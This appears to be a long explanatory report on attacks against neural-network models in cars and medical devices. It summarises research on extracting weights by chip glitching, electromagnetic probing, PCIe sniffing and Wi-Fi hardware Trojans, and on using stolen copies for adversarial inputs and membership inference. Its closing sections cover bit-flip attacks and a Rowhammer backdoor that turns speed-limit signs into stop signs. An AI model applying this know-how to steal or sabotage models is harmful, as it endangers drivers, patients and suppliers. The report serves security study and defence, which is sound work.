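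Katze (2025) later presented a second weakness in the same chip in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a flaw in its USB recovery mode that can also be exploited on Autopilot hardware. The Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association that hosted the talk, says the flaw affects every Tegra X2 and can't be patched. Katze needed fault injection to find the flaw, but someone exploiting it over USB may not.

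In 2023 a TU Berlin team glitched the chip that Tesla designed for the third generation of Autopilot, reportedly with tools that cost about 600 euros. The glitch let them start a recovery version of the operating system that accepts remote logins, which gave them root access (full administrator rights). According to CCC's summary of their talk, the team could extract code, user data and a key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), the team spent several months tuning its circuit. Proprietary file formats then slowed the analysis, and encryption kept part of the data out of reach. Keysight also claims that any professional laboratory could easily repeat the attack, but it sells test equipment and has an interest in that claim. Neither account mentions extracted neural networks, though Keysight refers to "proprietary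 Tesla IP", which might include them but could equally be ordinary software.

Better evidence about the networks comes from the team's work on the fourth generation. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, found that largely the same attack still worked, although they had to remove more components from the board. They also worked out how this version protects its weights:

1. The car downloads the weights from Tesla in encrypted form.
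2. Tesla sends the key for them separately, encrypted so that only that car's computer can open it.
3. A small processor on the chip decrypts the key, and the computer stores it in flash memory under a different encryption.
4. When Autopilot needs a network, the chip loads the encrypted weights into secure memory and decrypts them there. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

The third step is the weak point because the small processor briefly holds the decrypted key in its own memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract. Someone with both the key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the weights on another computer. The team warns that glitching threatens Tesla's software and "especially weights", but does not report decrypting a network or running one elsewhere.

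After decrypting a model file, a thief would still have to work out how the weights fit together and rebuild the software that prepares the camera images and interprets the outputs. Older cars may be easier targets, since the same slides describe the storage in Autopilot computers before the third generation as unencrypted. The TU Berlin team also sees a benefit in breaking these protections, because they keep crash investigators from camera recordings as well as competitors from the models.

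### Working out weights from electromagnetic traces

Even if a chip's start-up checks and encryption hold, an attacker can still measure the power it draws and the electromagnetic field around it while it computes. Every calculation switches transistors, which changes both signals by an amount that depends slightly on the numbers involved. A common approximation is that the signal grows with the number of 1s in the binary form of the number the chip is handling.

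A convolutional network multiplies a small grid of weights by a patch of the image and adds up the products one after another:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j x_j

Here x_j is an input the attacker knows, w_j is a secret weight and s_j is the running total. Suppose the first weight is 80, the 8-bit form of the 0.8 in the nine-parameter network, and the attacker supplies the inputs 1, 3 and 5. The totals are 80, 240 and 400, which contain two, four and three 1s in binary. If the attacker wrongly guesses 43, the predicted totals are 43, 129 and 215, with four, two and six 1s. A signal that is weakest for the first input and strongest for the second fits 80 but not 43.

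The attacker tries all 256 possible values of the first weight and keeps the one whose predictions rise and fall most closely with the measurements. Real signals are so noisy that this takes hundreds of thousands or even millions of recordings. Once the attacker knows the first weight, they also know the first total and can find the second weight in the same way. Finding nine weights this way takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing all nine together would take about 5 × 10²¹.

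Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on two Jetson boards, small Nvidia computers for running neural networks inside devices. They removed the heatsink, placed a probe beside the chip and recorded its emissions while it processed known inputs. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can practise on an identical board to learn when each weight leaks.

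| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit, with a fractional part | 8-bit integer |
| Recording the emissions | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million parameters in its standard form, so even the larger set of recovered weights is less than 0.2% of the model. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need about 60 years to recover the whole model, although an attacker can divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the computing resources for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

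In the deeper layers on the 8-bit board, the chip adds four products in a single step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero would isolate one weight. This worked on a network with only one layer, but nobody has yet shown that an attacker can create such inputs deep inside a large network.

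In the 16-bit experiment, the researchers filled the network with random parameters instead of training it. They showed that the chip leaks the values, but they had no working copy to test for accuracy or agreement with the original. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which a carmaker cannot do once it has sold the car. No one has yet demonstrated the attack on car hardware. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) rates the attack's relevance to vehicles as "analogical", not direct, and lists tests on actual automotive hardware as an open problem.

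Larger networks usually run on Tensor Cores, specialised circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, which the earlier Jetson attack did not cover. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted weights from a small two-layer test network running on these circuits, again on a Jetson Orin Nano. The chip runs calculations in step in groups of 32, and the method predicts the energy used by a whole group instead of one calculation. It also combines several sums that depend on the same weight, since a convolutional network applies each weight to many parts of the image. Both changes reduce the number of recordings an attacker needs.

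The same team detected emissions from a desktop graphics card running a language model from 100 cm away, through glass. They describe this part of the work as exploratory. Their point about fine-tuned models is a more immediate concern. If a company starts from a public model and trains only a small set of weights on its own data, a thief needs to steal only those weights and can download the rest. A hospital supplier that builds its product this way could lose everything valuable in it to an attack that recovers less than one per cent of the parameters.

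### Getting the architecture, or part of each weight

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can often get it from similar measurements. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a classifier trained on a Jetson Nano's emissions easily distinguished 15 well-known architectures. This method picks a design from a list, so it would not be enough for a network that a company designed itself. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) instead reconstructs a network's structure step by step from the magnetic field of a graphics card. Neither method recovers the weights, but the architecture still helps a thief because attacks that recover weights usually assume the attacker already knows it.

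Some attacks recover only part of each model parameter. In *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) studied such an attack on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips inside many connected devices. A laser aimed at the right spot can force a stored bit to read as 1. If the model's output changes, the bit must have been 0. If it doesn't, the bit was probably 1, though it may have been a 0 that didn't affect the output for that input. The researchers therefore designed inputs for which changing a bit was likely to change the output.

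With about 1,500 such inputs, they recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits in a network of 89,440 parameters. In an 8-bit integer, the most significant bit gives the sign. They then used the recovered bits to guide the training of a substitute model, which came close to the target's accuracy with only 8% of the original training data. DeepSteal, an earlier attack, had obtained such bits through Rowhammer.

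This was a simulation, although earlier laboratory work had shown that a laser can force single bits in this type of memory. The procedure tests every bit of every parameter against every input. For this small network, that could mean about a billion predictions, each with a precisely aimed fault. The figure of 1,500 inputs therefore understates the effort needed on a real device.

### Intercepting the traffic to a graphics card

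In many servers, the graphics card is a separate board that receives the model from the main processor over a link called PCIe. Anyone who can record unencrypted traffic on this link can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from a physical trace. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) did this with a protocol analyser, an instrument that sits between the processor and the card and logs the traffic.

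The recording is hard to interpret. Classifying one image produces millions of data packets, which often arrive out of order, and only 1 to 2% of them are useful. Nvidia does not document the commands in these packets. The researchers first ran models they knew and noted which piece of graphics code belonged to which type of layer. They then recorded the target model while it classified a single image and used their notes to rebuild the model.

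They tested three models with about 274,000 to 15 million parameters on three types of Nvidia card. Rebuilding each model took 5 to 17 minutes. The copies had the same parameters as the originals and the same accuracy on 10,000 test images. Unlike the attack on the Jetson boards, this one recovered the complete model and did not require the attacker to know its architecture beforehand.

The main limit was the analyser's memory, which held 8 gigabytes, half for each direction of traffic. A model of about 500 megabytes produced slightly more traffic than fitted. The researchers point to a larger analyser with 64 gigabytes. The attack also needs a separate graphics card, so it suits a hospital server better than a car computer such as Tesla's, where the processor and neural-network accelerator are on the same chip. The attack is useful when the supplier has encrypted the disk and protected the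 processor's memory but the weights still travel unencrypted to the card. An administrator who can already copy an unencrypted model file does not need it.

### A chip that transmits its own weights

The attacks described so far require someone to hold the device or open the server. A hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a chip before it reaches the customer, lets a thief steal a model from within radio range. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues built one that transmits a model's weights during ordinary Wi-Fi use (*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, 2025).

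Every Wi-Fi transmission, or frame, starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The Trojan reads one byte of the weights from memory and hides it in this pattern by slightly weakening some of the frequencies. A weakened frequency stands for 1 and an unchanged one for 0. Ordinary receivers still synchronise and then discard the pattern, while the attacker's receiver decodes it.

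Barbaza and colleagues calculate a leak rate of about 3,100 bytes per second on a busy connection. At that rate, a digit-reading network takes 79 seconds to leak, an object detector 56 minutes, and a 22-megabyte image classifier just under two hours. With a weaker signal, some bits arrive wrong, so the attacker has to receive the weights several times and take a majority vote on each bit. Nine repetitions were enough for every model they tested, and at that number the largest would take nearly 18 hours. A model with a billion 8-bit parameters would need almost four days of continuous transmission to leak once.

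The attacker must know the architecture and must also control the chip's design or manufacture, or pay somebody who does. Few thieves can do that, but one successful Trojan would be in every chip of that design. The prototype had no AI accelerator on board, and the researchers fed in the weights from outside. They showed that the radio channel works, but not that a hidden circuit can collect the weights from a working accelerator.

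### Employees and intruders who copy files

An employee of the supplier may not need any equipment to take a model. In March 2019 Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, a former engineer on its Autopilot team, in a federal court in California. Tesla alleged that he had uploaded more than 300,000 files and directories, including complete copies of Autopilot-related source code, to his personal iCloud account before joining the US arm of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted uploading source code but denied stealing it, and he and Tesla settled in 2021.

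A thief who steals a model's source code does not necessarily get its weights. The source code of the nine-parameter network would contain its formulas with letters in place of the nine numbers. A thief would learn the architecture and perhaps how the company trains its models, but would still need suitable data and computing time to produce the numbers. Tesla's public allegations concern source code and do not establish that Cao took any trained weights. The number of files does not help settle this, because a single file can hold all of a model's weights.

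Two other well-known industry cases are even further from model theft. Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over roughly 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded, including laser sensor designs. Xiaolang Zhang, who had worked on Apple's car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets in a case that centred on a circuit-board design. None of the three cases documents the theft of a driving model's weights.

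In January 2024, the weights of a language model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked them. An employee of a hospital or carmaker that installs another company's model could leak it in the same way. An intruder who obtains an employee's password can copy the same files from outside.

There appears to be no public record of an insider or intruder copying the weights of a medical AI model. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened. US breach-reporting rules for hospitals cover patient information, so they would not require a hospital to report the theft of a model file alone. A supplier may also prefer not to disclose such a theft.

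### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access | Effort | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitching the start-up checks (Autopilot) | The computer, on a workbench | Months to develop, with cheap tools | Code, user data and keys; weights readable, but no reported copy |
| Electromagnetic probe (Jetson boards) | The opened device, an identical one and the architecture | Days of recording, then minutes per weight | Under 0.2% of the weights |
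| Forcing bits with a laser (simulated) | The device, its architecture and some training data | Up to a billion faulted predictions | Most sign bits, then an approximate copy |
| Recording PCIe traffic | The server and a protocol analyser | 5 to 17 minutes once prepared | The architecture and all the weights |
| Hardware Trojan | Chip design or manufacture, then Wi-Fi range | Seconds to hours per model | All the weights, with a few errors if the signal is weak |
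| Copying files | A login with the right permissions | Little more than the time to copy | Whatever the account can read, up to the complete model |

Copying the file is by far the easiest way to steal a model from a hospital's server, so hardware attacks are useful there only if the supplier has encrypted the file properly. On rented cloud computers, the main risk comes from the supplier's and the cloud provider's staff. A car owner usually has no login and has to attack the hardware. The decryption key is then a much better target than the weights, since extracting one key could expose all the weights at once, while a probe has to recover them one by one.

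## What an attacker can do with a stolen model

A thief may run or sell a copied model as a product, use it to craft inputs that fool the original, search it for the stored bits that would do the most damage if changed, or try to find out whose records trained it. A copy run or sold as a product has to be accurate, but a rough one is often enough for crafting misleading inputs. Finding the most damaging bits to change has usually required the exact weights. Finding out whose records trained the model may not require a copy at all.

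### Running an unlicensed replica

An exact copy of the radiology model gives the same diagnoses as the original on the day of the theft, provided the thief also took the files that prepare the scans, but a hospital that uses the copy gets none of the supplier's later work. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, the supplier will not check the copy's answers against confirmed diagnoses. If the supplier finds that the model misses a type of fracture and updates it, only licensed customers receive the update, and the copy continues to miss those fractures.

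Even the supplier's original tests don't apply to an approximate copy, because its parameters are different. The thief's own tests may also be misleading. Suppose a copy agrees with its target on 960 of 1,000 patients. If 50 of the patients are children and 30 of the 40 disagreements concern them, agreement is 99% for adults but only 40% for children. This could easily happen if the thief's query images included few children. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit models' explanations, describes a similar problem with decision trees, where testing on ordinary cases can show high agreement but leave whole branches unchecked because those cases never reach them. In the lung-ultrasound experiment by Raj and colleagues, the copy lost far more accuracy on COVID-19 than it did overall.

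In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) tested how much a copy's high agreement with its target guarantees. They copied classifiers for three kinds of medical image, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. On chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the target on about 96% of images. Yet at least one variant disagreed with the copy on 30% to 74% of the images, depending on the attack and how many units were off.

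Those percentages make the disagreement look larger than it is, because an image counts if even one of the 5,000 variants disagrees. No single variant differed from the copy on more than about 4% of the X-rays. The results on census data are more worrying, because variants with similar agreement treated Black and white people differently when predicting income and employment. Baltz and colleagues did not run this comparison on patients.

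### Crafting inputs that fool the original

Someone with a copy can calculate how each change to an input would move the score, instead of finding out by trial and error on the original. Suppose a thief has queried the nine-parameter network and obtained this approximation:

score ≈ 1.25x₁ − 0.10x₂ − 0.60

When both units are active, the original model's score is 1.31x₁ − 0.15x₂ − 0.61. The copy correctly shows that the size of the spot, x₁, affects the score much more than its density, x₂. For the patient with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5, the thief lowers the size until the copy's score turns negative, at 0.52, and continues to 0.50 to be safe. There the copy's score is −0.025 and the original's is −0.03, so the original's decision is also to send the patient home. If the copy had been less accurate and its score had turned negative at 0.60, the thief might have stopped too early to change the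 original's decision.

An attack "transfers" if inputs crafted on one model also fool another. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) measured how much knowing only the target's architecture helps. Their method, later named DeepSniffer, infers the architecture from the timing of a graphics card's operations and the memory addresses it accesses, but not the data. Different types of layer leave different traces, and designers tend to arrange layers in familiar orders. The researchers treated these sequences of layers like spoken sentences and trained a speech-recognition model on randomly generated networks to identify the layers. On seven well-known networks, it made between 2 and 13 errors per 100 layers.

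They then attacked ResNet18, an image classifier. They trained four substitute models with the recovered architecture, crafted images that fooled all four, and tested whether ResNet18 gave the wrong label they had chosen. It did so 75.9% of the time. Images crafted with substitutes from other network families succeeded only 14.6% to 25.5% of the time, and those crafted with other members of the ResNet family succeeded 43% of the time.

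The researchers took the traces from Nvidia's profiling software instead of a probe on the circuit board, so they did not show how easily a thief could record them. ResNet18 is also a popular public design, so an attacker who guessed it would presumably have done about as well without recording anything.

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) recovered part of a network's weights by using Rowhammer to read memory instead of changing it. Whether a weak memory cell flips depends partly on the bits in neighbouring rows, so an attacker can watch cells in their own memory and infer the bits next to them. On a desktop computer with older memory, the attack took about ten days to recover roughly 90% of the most significant bits of a network with 11 million weights.

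Knowing a weight's most significant bit halves the range of values it can have. The researchers trained a substitute model whose weights were constrained to these ranges, using about 8% of the original training images and none of the target's outputs. They then used the substitute to alter test images, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range. The table's last column gives the share of altered images that the target still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. All figures are percentages.

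| Test images | What the attacker knew | Agreement with target | Target's accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 10 classes | Architecture only | 73.59 | 62.58 |
| | Some leading bits (3.9 days) | 78.24 | 54.80 |
| | Most leading bits (10.4 days) | 90.60 | 2.21 |
| | All weights | 100 | 0.00 |
| Everyday objects, 100 classes | Architecture only | 33.97 | 42.70 |
| | Part of the weights | 64.11 | 6.61 |
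| | All weights | 100 | 0.00 |
| Traffic signs | Architecture only | 98.01 | 68.28 |
| | Part of the weights | 98.77 | 43.50 |
| | All weights | 100 | 4.32 |

Zhao and colleagues say that higher agreement makes a copy more valuable for later attacks. The table supports this within each set of images, but agreement doesn't reliably predict a copy's value across tasks. A substitute that agreed with its target on only 64% of the 100-class images was almost as useful for later attacks as the exact weights. On traffic signs, the substitute agreed with its target 98.77% of the time, yet the target still classified 43.5% of the altered images correctly. Rakin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger size of the sign images. Two models can also have different decision boundaries even when they give the same answer on nearly every ordinary sign.

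The advantage of stealing a medical model over training a similar one varies from model to model. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) attacked their target models using stand-ins they had trained, not stolen copies. They measured the damage by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the target's AUC on images altered using each stand-in.

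| Stand-in used for the attack | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

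These networks all started training from random parameters. Many developers instead start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. When the target and the stand-in both started this way and shared an architecture, the attack lowered the target's AUC on eye photographs from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning it ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. An attacker hardly needs to steal a model built entirely from public parts. Theft does more harm to a supplier that uses private scans and an unusual architecture, because it gives the attacker a closer match to the target than an independently trained stand-in would.

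### Choosing which bits to change

An attacker who wants to tamper with stored parameters has to know which of them matter. With the exact weights, the attacker can calculate how much each bit flip would increase the model's errors and choose the most damaging flips. Rakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing tens of weights, out of millions, made a network useless.

A copy trained on the target's answers is much less helpful here, even if it behaves identically. Suppose the thief's copy is the equivalent version of the nine-parameter network, with h₁ doubled and the 1.2 halved. The original stores the 1.2 as 120, and the copy stores its 0.6 as 60. Flipping the bit worth 64 turns the original's 120 into 56, which lowers the example patient's score from 0.49 to 0.03. The same flip turns the copy's 60 into 124, which raises the score to 1.42. A thief who planned the attack on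 the copy would therefore expect the target's score to rise, when it would actually fall.

Some attacks choose which bits to change without knowing the model's parameters, but most start from the exact parameters. DeepSteal recovers bits of the original model's weights, so its output might help an attacker choose. Rakin and colleagues tested their substitute models only for accuracy, agreement with the original, and usefulness in creating inputs that mislead it.

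### Finding out whose records trained the model

Membership inference works because models tend to assign slightly higher confidence to their answers on records they were trained on. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured how much this exposes individual patients in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*.

The attacker must already have the patient's record, or part of it, and sends it to the target once. To interpret the answer, the attacker also needs one or more reference models trained on similar data. These show what confidence to expect for a record that was in the training set and for one that was not. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 target models for each of seven medical datasets, each on a random selection of patients. For each record, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not:

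AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' transformed confidence, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. If the means are 3 and 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.92. If the means are 0.1 apart instead, it is 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

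On average across patients, the attack did little better than guessing. But it worked almost perfectly on a few patients in every dataset, and the number of such patients rose with model size. On a set of skin images, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for none of the patients with the smallest model, but for about one in ten with the largest model reported.

The risk also differed between groups. Among the 1% of emergency-department records most exposed to the attack, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset, and Black patients 31% more often. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected. Knolle and colleagues attribute the differences at least partly to group size, since a model has fewer similar records to learn from when a patient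 belongs to a small group.

They also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a third as the only reference, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. In this test the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so some of the success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

None of these attacks needed a stolen model. Knolle and colleagues say that attackers who have the parameters pose a larger threat, but they did not test such attacks. With an exact copy, an attacker can at least test any number of patients without the supplier noticing. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, warns that copies obtained through queries can also leak personal data. The only information such a copy has about the training patients comes from the original model's answers, so it will probably reveal less than the original.

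### From a stolen model to an injured person

Warnings about model theft in cars and hospitals often rest on an argument with four premises:

1. The thief's copy is good enough to craft misleading inputs.
2. Those inputs also fool the original.
3. The attacker can get them in front of the original's camera or into its stream of scans.
4. Nothing else in the car or hospital catches the mistake.

An exact copy of the model file clearly meets the premise about quality, and DeepSteal shows that part of the weights may be enough. It is less certain that attacks will transfer. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches for traffic signs transferred between academic networks up to 74% of the time, but worked much less well against one of them.

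Commercial cars have been harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used stickers from published attacks to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models sold by leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, stand-in model and car, 28 had no effect, although at least one of the other two worked every time. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

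The researchers designed the stickers on public models, without copies of the cars' own, so this test doesn't show what a thief could do. However, they found one obstacle that a stolen model wouldn't remove, which is that the cars remembered a detected sign until they had passed it. A sticker meant to hide a sign must therefore work every time the camera could detect the sign. If it has a 90% chance of working on each of 20 independent occasions, it has only a 12% chance of working on all 20. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model.

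The same memory means that the rest of the system can make an attack worse as well as catch it. If a fake sign fools the camera only 10% of the time, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts, and the car then keeps the sign in memory.

An attack is easy to deliver on a road, where anyone can put a sticker on a sign. In a hospital, the attacker has to alter a scan before the model reads it. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 servers. This shows weak security, but it doesn't show that an attacker could replace an image in a patient's file. Bortsova and colleagues also point to insiders, such as a clinic that wants insurers to pay for unnecessary treatment. An insider could falsify the diagnosis directly, but the researchers argue that an altered scan might be harder to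 detect.

A radiologist who reads the scan independently can still catch the model's mistake, because these attacks leave the signs of disease in the image. If the model decides which scans a radiologist sees first, or sees at all, the mistake may cause harm before anyone notices. Reported success rates don't help to estimate how likely someone is to catch the mistake. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compared 3,500 combinations of medical images, models and attacks, and found that an attack's success rate was unrelated to how much it visibly changed the image.

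A stolen model could therefore lead to harm, but none of these experiments followed the whole route from the theft to a dangerous decision by a working car or hospital. For cars, it is uncertain whether the attack would transfer and whether other safeguards would fail. For hospitals, the main doubt is whether an attacker who doesn't work there could deliver the attack.

### A driving model that anyone can download

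The driving model in openpilot is public, so its safety can't depend on keeping the model secret. An attacker can use the exact weights to craft misleading inputs without having to steal the model. Researchers have also used openpilot to test bit flips.

The developer of openpilot, comma.ai, says in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, and that users are welcome to experiment with the models. A separate device, the panda, limits the commands that openpilot can send to the car. The driver must always be able to take over by pressing the brake, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react.

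This is a good argument against relying on secrecy, but it depends on an attentive driver. Under openpilot's limits, the car can move one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, which is enough to leave its lane. At 110 km/h it travels about 27 metres in that time. The limits protect a driver who is watching the road, which may be why comma.ai also tells users not to change the driver monitoring. A misled model could still injure someone whose attention has wandered. The same defence would not work in a robotaxi, which has no driver to take over.

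Those who favour secrecy can argue that it is worth having even if it does not stop every attack, because it adds to defence in depth, the use of several protections so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. In the ResNet18 experiment, attackers who did not know the architecture succeeded at most about a third as often as those who did. Bortsova and colleagues also advise medical developers to keep design details secret, in addition to using other defences.

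That reply is a good reason to keep a model secret, but not to assume it will stay secret. A supplier can change a leaked password in minutes, but to replace a leaked model it must train and test a new one, which may be similar enough for the old attacks to work. One extracted copy also exposes every car that runs the same version. Carmakers and medical suppliers should therefore test their other safeguards against an attacker who already has the weights.

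## How a few changed bits alter a neural network

An attacker who can alter a model's stored parameters needs to change only a few of them to affect its behavior. A single flipped bit can change a weight by less than a millionth or multiply it by more than 10³⁸, depending on the number format and on which bit flips. Most flips are harmless, so the attacker's main task is to find the few that cause damage.

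### Two number formats

In an 8-bit integer, every bit has a fixed value. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1:

value = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

The number 3 is stored as 00000011, which is 2 + 1. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. If the scale is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. No flip can take the integer outside the range from −128 to 127, so the format limits how much a flip can change the weight.

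A 32-bit floating-point number has no such narrow range. It consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number m:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2²³)

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so e is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and s and m are zero. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, which makes e 254 and the value 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

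| Stored number | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (8-bit integer) | Lowest | 2 |
| | Third-lowest | 7 |
| | Second-highest | 67 |
| | Top | −125 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| | Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

### Following the error through a layer

Suppose the nine-parameter network that scores spots on scans also measures how sharp the spot's edge is, x₃, and gives it a weight of 0.03 in the first unit:

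h₁ = max(0, 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.03x₃ − 0.2)

For a patient with x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 0.8, the sharpness adds 0.024 to the first unit's sum, and the score is 0.52. After the top-bit flip, the weight is −1.25 and the sharpness subtracts 1, so the sum falls to −0.28 and the cut-off turns it into zero. The score drops to −0.37, and the network sends the patient home. The first unit now stays at zero for every patient with a sharpness of 0.8 or more, however large or dense the spot, so the network sends all of them home.

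In a larger network, the wrong value passes to the next layer and affects many units there. A convolutional network also reuses each weight across the picture, so one changed weight causes errors throughout it.

A larger change to a weight does not always do more harm. Suppose the original nine-parameter network stores its weights in the 32-bit format and the top exponent bit of the second unit's −0.5 weight flips. The weight becomes −1.7 × 10³⁸, but the cut-off turns the unit's negative sum into zero, and the example patient's score rises only from 0.494 to 0.564. The same flip in the first unit's 0.4 weight raises the score to about 8 × 10³⁷, and the network then refers every patient whose spot has any density.

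### Why most random flips do nothing

Most single-bit flips change a number only a little. Flipping any one of the four lowest bits of an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 8, in a range of 255. In the 32-bit format, 23 of the 32 bits store the fraction, and flipping one of them changes the number by at most half its value.

Many of the remaining errors do not change the network's answer. A unit in an image network may add up several hundred products, so a moderate change in one hardly affects the sum. Some units output zero for a given image with or without the error, and the final answer depends only on which score is highest. In the nine-parameter network, flipping the lowest bit of the stored 120 raises the example patient's score by 0.007, which does not change the decision.

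*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-18, which reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) flipped random sign bits in 48 image classifiers, and even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy.

Floating-point networks are safe from random bit flips only because few of them hit a weight's top exponent bit. When Rakin and colleagues flipped that bit in one randomly chosen weight of a floating-point ResNet-18, the network stopped working. An attacker can target almost any weight, as long as the flip hits that bit.

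### The Bit-Flip Attack of 2019

Rakin and colleagues designed their attack for quantised networks, where flipping one bit at random rarely does much damage. Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the intended ones, and the attack flips bits to raise the loss as steeply as possible. The attacker needs the architecture, the weights and a small batch of sample images, but not the training data or the correct labels, because the network's outputs before the attack serve as the intended ones.

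The search repeats four steps:

1. For every bit, calculate how strongly the loss responds to it. This is the effect of the weight multiplied by the value of the bit, so high bits in influential weights rank first.
2. In each layer, flip the top-ranked bit, measure the loss and flip the bit back.
3. Compare the layers and keep the one flip that raised the loss most.
4. Start again with the altered network.

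The second step is necessary because the ranking assumes small changes, and a flip may be a large one. In the nine-parameter network, the example patient's score changes by 0.72 for each unit of change in the parameter 1.2, but by only 0.10 for each unit of change in the parameter −0.7, so an attacker trying to lower the score would start with the 1.2. Flipping its top bit lowers the score by 0.92.

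The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes and counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2%. Guessing gives 0.1%.

| Network | Bits that store the weights | Accuracy of the 8-bit version | Flips needed (median of five trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
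| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

In the best-known result, 13 bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 69.8% before its weights were converted to 8 bits. The number of flips needed depends on which sample images the attacker uses. In five trials on ResNet-32, a smaller network for tiny photographs, the attack needed between 8 and 31 flips. Storing the weights with 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 gave no clear protection.

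### General failure, a chosen error or a backdoor

The 2019 attack makes all the model's answers no better than guesses. A radiology department would probably notice this quickly, but a car might leave its lane before anyone could react. An attacker may instead want one specific error, such as a "normal" result for one patient, with correct answers for everyone else. This is harder because the attacker has to find bit changes that produce the error without affecting the other answers.

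An attacker who wants to cause errors on demand can plant a backdoor. The slides for *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) give the example of a model that classifies speed-limit signs from 20 to 120 km/h as stop signs when the attacker's trigger is present.

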